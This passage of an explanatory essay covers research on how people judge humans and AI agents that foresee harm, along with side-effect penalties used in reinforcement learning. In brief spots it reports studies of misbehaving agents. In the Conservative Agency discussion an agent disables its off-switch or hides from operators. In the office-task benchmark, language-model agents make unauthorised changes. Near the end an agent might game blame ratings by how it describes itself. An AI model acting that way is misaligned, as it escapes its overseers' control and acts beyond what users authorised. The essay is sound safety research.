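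### What happens to the company

People who are less outraged at an algorithm aren't necessarily less outraged at the company that uses it. In another of Bigman and colleagues' experiments, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning of the discrimination. It rose from 24 to 65 when the company used an algorithm and from 11 to 60 when it used a human. The increase was smaller for the algorithm, but participants had disliked its use from the start, and the final ratings did not differ significantly.

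The results were clearer for legal liability. In the last experiment, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing the company under a law that required proof of intentional discrimination. Their agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had screened the applications and 67 when a human had, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. This seems a reasonable reading of the law they were given, since an algorithm's scores are weaker evidence of the company's intent than a recruiter's.

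Under the doctrine of disparate impact in US employment law, an employer can also be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. The Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about diploma and test requirements that kept Black workers out of better jobs. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, but may still lose if it refuses an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, although an order cannot repeal the statute that contains the rule.

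Disparate impact law resembles the doctrine of double effect without the conditions about intention. Liability depends on whether there is a good enough reason for the practice and whether the employer could have done less harm. A company sued on this basis can't defend itself by pointing out that its algorithm has no prejudices. Jurors might still feel less outrage at an algorithm, but the experiment on liability didn't test whether that would affect their verdict under this rule.

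People can direct their anger at the humans behind the system. When an AI in *Blaming Humans and Machines* gave explanations that openly relied on gender or race, people blamed its developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more. *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* reports seven studies in which people tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans, and were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination.

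### Innocent people whom the police expect to burden

In policing, the harm also falls on people who benefit little from the action, but the goal is public safety rather than profit. A patrol-planning system sends officers to streets where it predicts crime, and innocent residents are stopped and questioned more often. A risk-scoring system gives high scores to some people who would never have committed an offence. A face-matching system flags passers-by who merely look like a suspect.

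A police force can calculate some of this harm in advance. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera in a day, and ten of them are wanted. The system recognises nine of the ten. It also wrongly matches one in 2,000 of the 80,000 people from the majority group and one in 500 of the 20,000 from a minority. That makes 40 false matches in each group, so the police stop 89 people, 80 of them innocent. An innocent person from the minority is four times as likely to be stopped as one from the majority.

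Each of those 80 stops is a mistake, because the officer is looking for somebody else. Yet before the day begins, the force can be practically certain that it will stop some innocent people, and stopping them does not help catch the nine. The same harm is a mistake in the individual case and a foreseen side effect of the policy. The force could demand a closer match before it acts, which would spare some innocent people but let more wanted people go. But if commanders want frequent stops to deter crime, the burden on innocent people becomes a means of deterrence.

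### What the law asks of the police

The law treats this kind of harm differently in policing and in war. The United Nations' 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials allows police to use force only when it is strictly necessary, and its commentary refers to proportionality. Force is necessary if no gentler method would work, and proportionate if the harm is not too great for the lawful aim. The patrol planner in the fumes example would fail the necessity test if officers had time to move the neighbour out before firing the tear gas. Police must also count harm to the suspect, whereas only harm to civilians counts under the military rule of proportionality.

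Under US constitutional law, an officer's use of force must be objectively reasonable, and the Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) that the officer's motives do not affect whether it is. This is close to Scanlon's view that an act can be permissible whatever the agent's intentions.

Discrimination, however, violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if it is purposeful. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for public jobs, although legislators could foresee that it would keep many women out. The Court held that a government discriminates on purpose only if it acts "because of", not merely "in spite of", the harm to a group. Double effect draws the same line between an intended harm and a side effect. A police force therefore does not violate equal protection merely by continuing to use the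 camera despite its higher error rate for a minority. An employer whose hiring software produced a similar disparity could be liable under disparate impact.

### Evidence from courts

The closest experiments on criminal justice concern bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, in which the COMPAS program had scored the risk that the defendant would reoffend or fail to appear in court. In the first experiment, 200 people read about a judge who followed the advice of an AI or another human. In the second, 194 people read about an AI or a human judge who made the decision alone. Each participant assessed eight cases, four involving an AI, and learned whether the defendant had committed a new crime within two years.

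Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally in both experiments. They also judged the two similarly responsible for causing the outcome and similarly liable to compensate anyone harmed, although they assigned little blame or liability to either. But they thought humans had more authority and skill for the task, and more of a duty to see that it went well. When the agent made the decision alone, they praised the human more than the AI.

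Of all the kinds of responsibility in the survey, participants agreed most strongly that the agent should justify its advice or decision, and they expected this of an AI judge as much as of a human one. A system that forecasts a harm could partly meet this expectation by disclosing the forecast.

The equal blame is limited evidence, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The cases also don't describe the agent as foreseeing either harm (a new crime or the needless detention of a harmless defendant), and a risk score makes each a known risk at most.

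There are good reasons not to apply these results about courts to the police. A judge hears a defendant the police have already arrested and can explain the decision, while an officer may have only seconds to act on a match, and the person stopped may never learn why the system chose them. None of the experiments on AI agents described so far puts the agent in a police role, so any account of how people judge predictive policing or police robots has to rely on law and analogy.

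Real policing cases can also mislead. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive they had attached to a robot. A human operated the robot and the gunman was the intended target, so public reactions to his death would reveal little about how people judge an autonomous machine that foresees harm to a bystander.

### Do people react to the institution's indifference?

The answers about ACME show that people call a harm in business intentional even when the agent hasn't said it doesn't care about the harm. Indifference may still matter, because a company that goes ahead for profit after a forecast of pollution has already shown that it cares little about the harm. People were also less likely to say that Knobe's chairman had harmed the environment intentionally when he regretted the harm. The discrimination experiments suggest that people react more strongly to hostility, but participants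 saw a fair amount of prejudice even in the algorithm, so the experiments don't separate hostility from indifference.

The question is open for policing, because the bail experiments didn't vary whether the court cared about the people it wrongly detained. People might be more lenient with a police force than with a company, because accepting some false matches to catch dangerous people looks more like a hard choice than like greed. But they may also expect the police to care more about innocent people than a company does. On Pettit and Knobe's account, the same indifference would then seem worse in a police force, because it falls further short of what people expect.

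An experiment could test this with the face-matching camera. In one version, a chain of shops uses it to catch thieves who cost the chain money. In the other, a police force uses it to catch the same thieves, and the same 80 innocent people are stopped. Each institution learns the figure and keeps using the camera. It then says it doesn't care, says nothing, or says it regrets the stops but sees no better way. If people react to indifference, their judgments should change with the statement. If they object to private gain, they should judge the shops more harshly than the police even when both express regret.

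## Studies that compare domains directly

Results from separate medical and military stories cannot show that the domain caused a difference in people's judgments, because the stories also vary in stakes, victims, consent and wording.

The fumes example holds most of these constant, but its versions do not match perfectly. The dosing agent treats patients who have an infection, while the targeting system saves people from enemy soldiers. People may accept more harm from an action that stops an attack.

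Psychologists face the same problem when they compare kinds of moral rule, which they also call domains. In *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, Sweetman and Newman tried to reproduce a finding that intent matters less when people judge purity violations, such as incest, than when they judge harms, such as poisoning. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) investigates whether that finding is an artefact of stories that also differed in severity, context, how weird the act was and whether it affected the agent or someone else.

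A single story also represents a whole domain poorly. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether various AI systems should exist, scoring yes as 1 and no as −1. Systems for personal health averaged 0.68, and systems that replace workers averaged 0.18. The two categories therefore differed by 0.50, but averages for the five jobs in the second category differed by as much as 0.90, from −0.24 for a primary school teacher to 0.66 for the most acceptable job.

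### Who should make the decision

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) covered driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it was for a human or a machine to make the decision, whether that agent should make it, and whether that agent should be forbidden to make it. Each row of the table is a separate experiment with about 220 to 240 people.

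| Decision | Harm in the story | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in a car | None described | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.60 |
| Parole | None described | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child | Known risk: 5% chance of death, and he dies | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike on a suspected terrorist | Known risk: possible civilian deaths, and four children die | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.26 |

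People preferred the human in all four fields, and the preference was weakest for surgery. The stories differ in much more than the field, so this doesn't show that people trust machines more in medicine than in war. In the surgery story, the operation could have cured the child who bore the risk, and his parents could not be reached. In the war story, the missile missed its target and killed four children who had nothing to gain from the strike.

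Results also varied within each field. The gap ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 points on the five-point scale in later versions of the drone story, and from 0.5 to 0.9 in versions of the surgery story. The ranges don't overlap, so the contrast is probably real, but it may be specific to these two stories.

None of the stories includes a foreseen side effect in the strict sense, because nobody expects the deaths with near certainty. The ratings also concern who should decide, not whether the harm was permissible. Someone could think that a machine should not order surgery and still think that operating was the right choice. People preferred the human doctor even when the operation succeeded.

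Bigman and Gray trace the aversion partly to people's belief that machines lack a full mind. They divide mind into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. Giving the medical computer an emotional voice did not make it significantly more acceptable. When people chose between the computer and a doctor, 7% chose the computer if both had the same success rate, and 72% chose it if it succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%. When people rated only one of the two, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

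People may also act differently from how they answer such questions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real moral decision and could delegate it. Participants delegated the decision significantly more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person.

### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) made the broadest comparison in *How Humans Judge Machines*. They wrote more than 80 scenarios and gave them to 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant judged seven or eight scenarios, in which the agents were either all humans or all machines. For most scenarios, participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was.

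People saw either a lot of intention in human actions or very little, while their ratings of machines' intention varied less. As a result, they excused humans more readily for accidents. When a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian, people saw more intention if the car was self-driving than if a human was driving. When a recruiter or an admissions officer discriminated, people saw more intention in a human than in a machine and judged the human more harshly.

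Hidalgo and colleagues summarise the pattern as people judging humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They fitted the same equation separately to judgments of humans and of machines, with every rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

wrongness = *a* + *b*₁ × harm + *b*₂ × intention + *b*₃ × harm × intention

Harm raised predicted wrongness more for machines than for humans, unless the action seemed highly intentional. When an action seemed wholly unintentional, moving from no harm to extreme harm raised predicted wrongness by 0.35 for a machine and 0.18 for a human. When it seemed fully intentional, the increases were 0.65 and 0.70.

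The slogan overstates this result, because people judged humans largely by outcomes too. Harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in wrongness for both kinds of agent, while intention alone explained at most 2%. The equation also treats harm and intention as fixed features of a scenario, which the researchers call a "heroic" assumption. People's ratings of both depended on whether the agent was human.

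The scenarios come from many fields, but the harm plays a different role in each.

| Scenario | Role of the harm | Whose action people judged worse |
|---|---|---|
| Car swerves and injures a pedestrian | Accident | Machine |
| Police ambush turns into a shoot-out that hits bystanders | Accident, or a risk the story doesn't mention | Machine |
| Police kill a man they mistake for a terrorist | Means of stopping a supposed threat, aimed at the wrong person | Machine |
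| Employer or university discriminates | Unclear whether anyone foresaw it | Human |
| Official gambles on evacuating a whole town and fails | Known risk | Machine |
| Official saves half the town for certain | Foreseen loss of the other half | Almost no difference |

The scenarios in this table differ in more than their field, so the results don't establish that people are harder on machines in policing and harder on humans in business. The police scenarios involve bloodshed and mistakes, while the hiring scenarios involve unfairness that looks deliberate. Other business scenarios are about a factory that orders too few parts and loses money, which is hard to compare with a shooting. The researchers explain the differences in judgment by the kind of harm and the apparent intention, and the field may have no effect of its own.

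The two evacuation scenarios are more informative about foresight, because both are set in the same field. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the people for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, people judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician. When the agent chose the certain option, they rated the two about equally for harm and morality. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results. People may therefore be less likely to judge a machine more harshly than a human when the agent openly accepts a harm than when a gamble fails. However, the people given up under the certain option die because they are not rescued, whereas the victims in the fumes example die because of what the agent does.

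### Machines that seem able to plan

If people judge machines differently because they see a different kind of mind, changing the description of the machine should change the standard they apply. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested this with 625 people in the UK in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. The agent, always called Alice, was either a human or one of four machines, described as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Participants judged nine scenarios, most of them from the earlier book.

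People judged the high-agency machine more like a human, while experience had no consistent effect. The team's equations give predictions for a disastrous accident, where harm is at its maximum and intention is zero.

| Agent | Predicted wrongness, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.41 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.58 |

The team concludes that greater agency makes harm count for less and intention for more, but the evidence is good only for the claim about harm. Their equations include only terms that were significant in both of their statistical models. This excludes a term that was significant in the model that adjusts for differences between participants. With that term included, greater agency made intention count for less at the study's typical level of harm.

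This experiment doesn't settle how people judge foreseen harm either. Its scenarios mostly involve accidents and unfair treatment, though the failed evacuation is a known risk. The experiment suggests that a study comparing domains must describe the machine's abilities in the same words throughout. Otherwise, people could judge a military system differently from a farm system because it sounds more capable rather than because it is used in war.

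### An experiment with all four domains

No published experiment appears to compare human and AI agents across medicine, business, policing and warfare while keeping the foreseen side effect the same. The fumes example is a good starting point, but an experimenter should also use the same kind of threat in every domain, either a natural danger or an attacker.

In the improved design, every scenario has a fire that has cut off ten people. The only way to save them is to release a smothering chemical, and the agent has a forecast that the fumes will almost certainly kill one person next door, who cannot get out. The agent works for a hospital, a farm, a police force or an army, and is either a human duty manager or an AI system. Each participant reads only one of the eight scenarios, because people who saw several might try to make their answers consistent.

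| Part of the design | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Foresight | States the same 99% forecast in every version and says nothing about whether the agent cares |
| Severity | Keeps ten people saved and one dead, and asks how bad the death was |
| Consent | Makes the victim an outsider whom nobody can contact, and checks that participants noticed |
| Questions before the decision | Asks whether the agent may release the chemical and whether it should |
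| Questions after the death | Asks about wrongness, intentionality, and blame for the agent and for its institution |
| Checks on understanding | Asks whether the agent expected the death, wanted it or needed it |
| Other possible explanations | Asks how realistic the story was and, before it begins, whether a machine can deserve blame |

In Carro and Lagnado's role-swapping study, the human and the AI do exactly the same thing. Comparisons should control for the victim's identity just as carefully, because it can change people's judgments. When Hidalgo and colleagues reran the mine-train story, 31% of people called the repairman's decision wrong whether he diverted the train or not. When the lone miner was his father, 39% called it wrong to divert the train and 20% called it wrong to do nothing.

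This control makes the scenarios less typical. Hospitals seldom fight fires with chemicals, and making the victim an outsider removes the duty of care that a hospital owes its patients. The experiment would therefore test whether the institution matters when everything else is equal, which is a narrower question than how people judge typical medical or military AI. Using several fire scenarios for each institution would guard against a result that depends on one odd story.

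The main result would be an interaction, meaning that the gap between human and AI differs across domains. Suppose average blame in the hospital is 40 for the human and 50 for the AI, and in the army 30 and 40. The domain affects blame, but the AI receives 10 points more in both, so there is no interaction. If blame for the army's AI were 55, the gap in the army would be 25 points and there would be an interaction.

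Interactions require large samples because each comparison involves four averages, all of them uncertain. If *d* is the difference between two gaps in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold is:

*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With four domains there are six pairs to compare, and a stricter threshold of 0.05/6 for each pair replaces 1.96 with 2.64.

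| Difference between the gaps | People per group, one planned comparison | People per group, all six pairs | Total for all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 | 194 | 1,552 |
| 0.3 | 349 | 539 | 4,312 |
| 0.15 | 1,396 | 2,153 | 17,224 |

The largest value is close to the difference between Bigman and Gray's drone and surgery gaps, but it is probably too optimistic for stories that match so closely. A trolley experiment by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied perceived agency) is a better guide. Students rated an AI's decision as less moral than a human's by about 0.3 standard deviations, so an interaction of 0.3 would mean a gap of that size in one domain and none in another.

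The researchers would have to recruit about 5,100 people to allow for 15% failing the comprehension questions, as happened in one of Bigman and Gray's experiments. A sample of that size would also make a negative result useful, because if the study found equal gaps in two domains, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend only about 0.17 standard deviations in either direction.

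## Penalties that train agents to avoid side effects

Experiments can show how people judge the harms an agent causes, but engineers first have to work out how to train it to cause fewer. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to collect as much reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward, which usually covers only the task.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward is the same whether or not the vase survives, so the robot will probably knock it over if going round takes any longer. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance.

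Engineers use "side effect" more loosely than philosophers do. Amodei and colleagues count any harm that the reward leaves out, whether or not the agent predicts it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study harms missing from the agent's model, which are closer to unforeseen accidents. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, objects to this vagueness because calling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers responsibility for it. Ashton argues that if the agent needs the harm to reach its goal, the harm is intended and is not a side effect.

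### Three measures of change

Since designers can't list every harm, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general. They expected most unplanned changes to be bad, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A side-effect penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward for changes that the task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it in this form:

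total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, *d* measures how far the current state differs from it, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot will take a short detour round a vase but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to make one.

A simple choice for *d* is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, since the agent can't undo either. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, measures how many other states have become harder to reach. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be the ease of getting from state *x* to state *s*. It equals *γ* to the power of the number of steps needed, where *γ* is a number slightly below 1, so it is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it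 can never get there. For a current state *c*, a baseline *b* and *n* possible states, the measure is:

*d*(*c*; *b*) = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0)

The agent pays for every state that has become harder to reach and gets no credit for those that have become easier.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of extra goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals. If *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, then:

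penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

total reward = task reward − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)

This penalty counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner and colleagues argue that a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding from operators it expects to switch it off, since hiding could preserve its abilities. The extra goals need not resemble what the designer cares about. In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to make the agent careful. One version still disabled its off-switch, because the penalty covered only effects one step ahead and the benefit of staying on came later.

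The third method replaces the penalty with a bonus. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could carry out some unknown next task. An agent that breaks a vase loses the bonus for any future task that needs the vase, such as arranging flowers.

bonus = *β* × *D* × Σ *F*(*i*) × *γ*^*N*ᵢ(*c*)

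*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and *N*ᵢ(*c*) is the number of steps it would take from the current state. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − *γ* before that. (If the number of steps is uncertain, the formula uses the expected value.)

This bonus can make the agent meddle. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt before it reaches a customer, because no future task can involve the dish once it has been eaten. A revised bonus gives credit only for tasks that would also have been possible by default. It replaces *N*ᵢ(*c*) with the larger of *N*ᵢ(*c*) and *N*ᵢ(*b*). In a fully predictable world, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

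The 2020 experiments used four puzzles, all tiny compared with a farm or a hospital. Agents without any bonus caused between one and three side effects per game. Agents with the revised bonus caused none in the three puzzles where the researchers could calculate the bonus exactly. In the largest puzzle, the researchers had to approximate it with a neural network, and the average fell from three side effects to about one.

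### Choosing the baseline

Each of the usual baselines has led to a different kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | Standard of comparison | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent blocks changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent doesn't prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions |

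The second failure appears in a test where the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline and the agent loses points at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

Stepwise inaction prevents this by penalizing each action only once, but sometimes an agent should undo what it did. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The penalty for opening the door already includes the broken vase, and the baseline for the next step assumes the vase will break, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*,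 concluded that none of the baselines then available let agents undo harmful effects while preventing unwanted undoing.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and an agent that controls a patient's ventilator could harm the patient by doing nothing.

### The fumes example in numbers

In the fumes example, ten people will die unless the agent acts, and the action will kill one person next door. For simplicity, we treat the 99% forecast as certain, ignore discounting, and give the agent one point for each person it rescues. We also replace the full set of states and future tasks with eleven extra goals, one for each person, worth 1 if that person is alive at the end and 0 otherwise. If the agent does nothing, only the neighbour's goal is worth 1. If it acts, only the other ten goals are worth 1.

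| Method | Total for doing nothing | Total for acting | The agent acts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 10 | Always |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 0 | 10 − *β*/11 | *β* is below 110 |
| Relative reachability, starting-state baseline | −10*β*/11 | 10 − *β*/11 | Always |
| Attainable utility preservation | 0 | 10 − 11*λ* | *λ* is below 0.91 |
| Future tasks, original bonus | *β*/11 | 10 + 10*β*/11 | Always |
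| Future tasks, revised bonus | *β*/11 | 10 | *β* is below 110 |

Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent by 11 units, ten of which are for the people it saves. If a designer combined this measure with the inaction baseline, the farm manager would have a reason to rescue the workers, earn its ten points and then let them die in the next fire.

The starting-state baseline and the original future-tasks bonus always favour the rescue because they reward an agent for stopping events that it did not cause. The same incentive makes an agent take the customer's sushi. Engineers call such behaviour interference and try to remove it, although most people would consider stopping a fire helpful.

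Each of these figures is the same for the dosing agent, the farm manager, the patrol planner and the targeting system, because the formulas include the number of people alive but not who employs the agent, what it owes the victim or which rules apply.

A penalty captures part of the doctrine of double effect. It makes the agent weigh the harm against the good, as the condition of proportion requires, and look for a less harmful way to reach its goal, as Walzer demanded. Suppose the drones could spare the neighbour by taking a longer route, but would lose two points. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent will take that route if *β* is above 22. But nothing in the formula corresponds to the conditions about intention and means.

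### Where penalties and people differ

The next table varies the farm manager's case one feature at a time. The penalty is relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and the trainer calculates it from what actually happens.

| Change to the case | Penalty | Related human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not foresee the death | Still *β*/11 | Much less blame for a robot that did not know about a harm |
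| Rescue depends on the death | Still *β*/11 | Fewer people say an automated system should act (73%, against 86% for a side effect) |
| Victim agreed to the risk | Still *β*/11 | People are less likely to say that a doctor killed a patient who agreed |
| Agent does nothing and ten people die | 0 | Some blame, often more for a robot than for a human |
| Agent works for another institution | Still *β*/11 | Unknown when everything else is equal |

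In the fertiliser experiment, blame depended mainly on what the agent knew, so a penalty based on results matches people's judgments poorly. But a trainer has good reason to penalise unforeseen harms too, because the agent needs to learn to predict them. If the penalty used only the agent's own forecast, an agent whose model left out the neighbour would receive no penalty for his death.

Consent matters in medicine even when the treatment helps. A penalty on lost options would not discourage a robot nurse from forcing medicine on a patient if the medicine left the patient healthier and able to do more. Attainable utility preservation might penalise the robot for the improvement, but the penalty would be just as large if the patient had asked for the medicine.

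The formulas also cannot reflect that the law counts victims differently in war and in policing. If the strike on the rocket launcher kills its crew of three as well as the civilian, the agent loses four goals instead of one, although the proportionality rule counts only the civilian. A penalty that treats everybody alike is therefore too strict for the law of war but about right for policing, where harm to suspects also counts.

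It is less clear that a penalty should vary by domain for reasons other than these legal differences. Without an experiment that isolates the effect of the domain, using the same penalty weight for a hospital and a farm would not contradict any established finding.

### Weights and limits

The simplest fix is to choose a different weight for each domain. This could make a hospital's agent more cautious than an army's, but it cannot make an agent treat harm as a side effect differently from harm as a means. The farm manager gains ten points and loses one goal whether the neighbour's death does nothing to help the rescue or brings the aircraft, so any value of *β* that permits the rescue in the first case also permits it in the second.

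Weights are also hard to set. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. Turner and colleagues found this promising in their grid worlds, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be very small. Lowering the weight by a single step could then turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm.

Separate weights for different kinds of change would be more useful than a single overall weight. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the overall weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant and a low one still allows toxic waste. A separate weight for toxicity would help, as would a weight of zero for combatants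 in the targeting system. However, the designer then has to decide how much each outcome matters, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

The same adjustment could keep the agent from being penalized for good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Amodei and colleagues write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

A hard limit could stop an agent from using harm as a means. Before comparing rewards, the agent would reject any plan that works only if someone is harmed. Ashton's procedure could help find such plans. It lists the outcomes the agent intends, adds every intermediate outcome they require, and treats only the rest as side effects. Under this limit, the farm manager could spray the fire but could not kill the neighbour to bring the aircraft. The limit requires a formal definition of intent and some access to the agent's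 plan, which a trained neural network may not contain in readable form.

The limit would also have the closeness problem, since a badly written rule would let the agent kill the neighbour and count only the death report, not the death, as its means. An absolute ban would be stricter than public opinion, because most of Hristova and Grinberg's participants wanted the automated system to act even when the death was a means. It would also rule out life-saving amputations. A limit on serious harm to people who haven't agreed to it would allow amputations that patients consent to, but the agent would need information about consent.

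### Asking before acting

An agent can ask people which changes are acceptable. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes nothing it is unsure about. If it finds none, it asks a person which things it may change. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty should prompt the agent to ask for feedback, not only lower its reward.

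In both cases, the agent asks its user or designer, who may not be the person it would harm. A hospital's agent can often ask the patient, but a farm manager's permission to pollute a river isn't consent from the people downstream. In the fumes example, there is no time to ask anyone.

Asking the user matters more now that many agents are language models that send emails, change calendars and update records. Recent tests of these agents focus more on whether the user permitted a change than on physical changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks each and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorised. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change. Some agents commented on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer, and others sent new invitations to outside partners after moving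 a meeting.

Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. Every model was instructed to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, but the models still made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs on such tasks.

The paper also reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper's scoring counts some ambiguous tasks as successful whatever the agent does. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. The rate across all tasks ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so current rates may differ.

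This test tracks consent and institutional rules more closely than a penalty on change does. It passes an authorised email that ruins a deal and fails a harmless comment that was not authorised. But it doesn't measure how bad the result was or whether the agent expected it.

Developers can also limit what an agent can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that gives each action only the access it needs and another that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Tool makers can label a tool "destructive", but the label is only advisory. The paper also reports an attempt to train agents to ask questions, but when a request could refer to more than one contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask which one the user meant.

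Researchers still use penalties on change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces that method's extra goals with scores from several evaluators and adjusts the weight after each observed failure.

### How much harm users tolerate

Another approach is to learn the penalty from people. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, the agent already knows its task, and people then approve or correct its actions or demonstrate better ones. The agent uses this feedback to predict which actions have unwanted effects, and the size of the penalty depends on the user's tolerance for those effects. The designer sets a limit, called slack, on how much worse the agent may do its task to avoid them. If avoiding a rug makes a delivery take ten times as long, the owner may prefer to let the rug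 get dirty.

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) measured people's tolerance of negative side effects in two surveys, one about a household robot and one about a self-driving car. Each survey produced 180 valid responses.

| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 77% |
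| Car drives fast through potholes and gives a bumpy ride | 88% |
| Car brakes hard at stop signs and jerks its passengers | 57% |

About half of the respondents in each survey said such side effects would not change their trust in the system. Another 34% in the robot survey and 43% in the car survey said their trust might suffer if the problem continued. In the robot survey, 74% were willing to put a protective sheet on the surface. In the car survey, 92.5% were willing to fit a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it.

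People were less tolerant of the more severe of the car's two side effects, which suggests that one general penalty would be too strict for some nuisances and too lenient for others. But these results are little evidence of how people would judge pollution, air strikes or wrongful arrests, because all the harms were minor and fell mostly on the people who owned or used the machine. Someone who accepts their own robot getting water on their wall, for example, hasn't agreed to let a neighbour's robot do it.

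### Are people's judgments a good target?

Penalties leave out much of what people care about, so the obvious remedy is to train agents directly on people's judgments. The main objection is that those judgments depend too much on wording. In O'Reilly and colleagues' experiments, removing the descriptions of mental states reversed the side-effect effect. Some of Chen and Xie's participants would have appeared to hold the opposite view if asked what the agent should do instead of what it may do.

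An agent trained on such ratings might learn to describe its actions well instead of choosing better ones. For example, it could present itself as a planner and a separate tool, since dividing an AI this way nearly halved the blame on its user in Carro and Lagnado's study. Blame is a particularly risky signal to train on because of the inverse outcome effect, if that effect is real.

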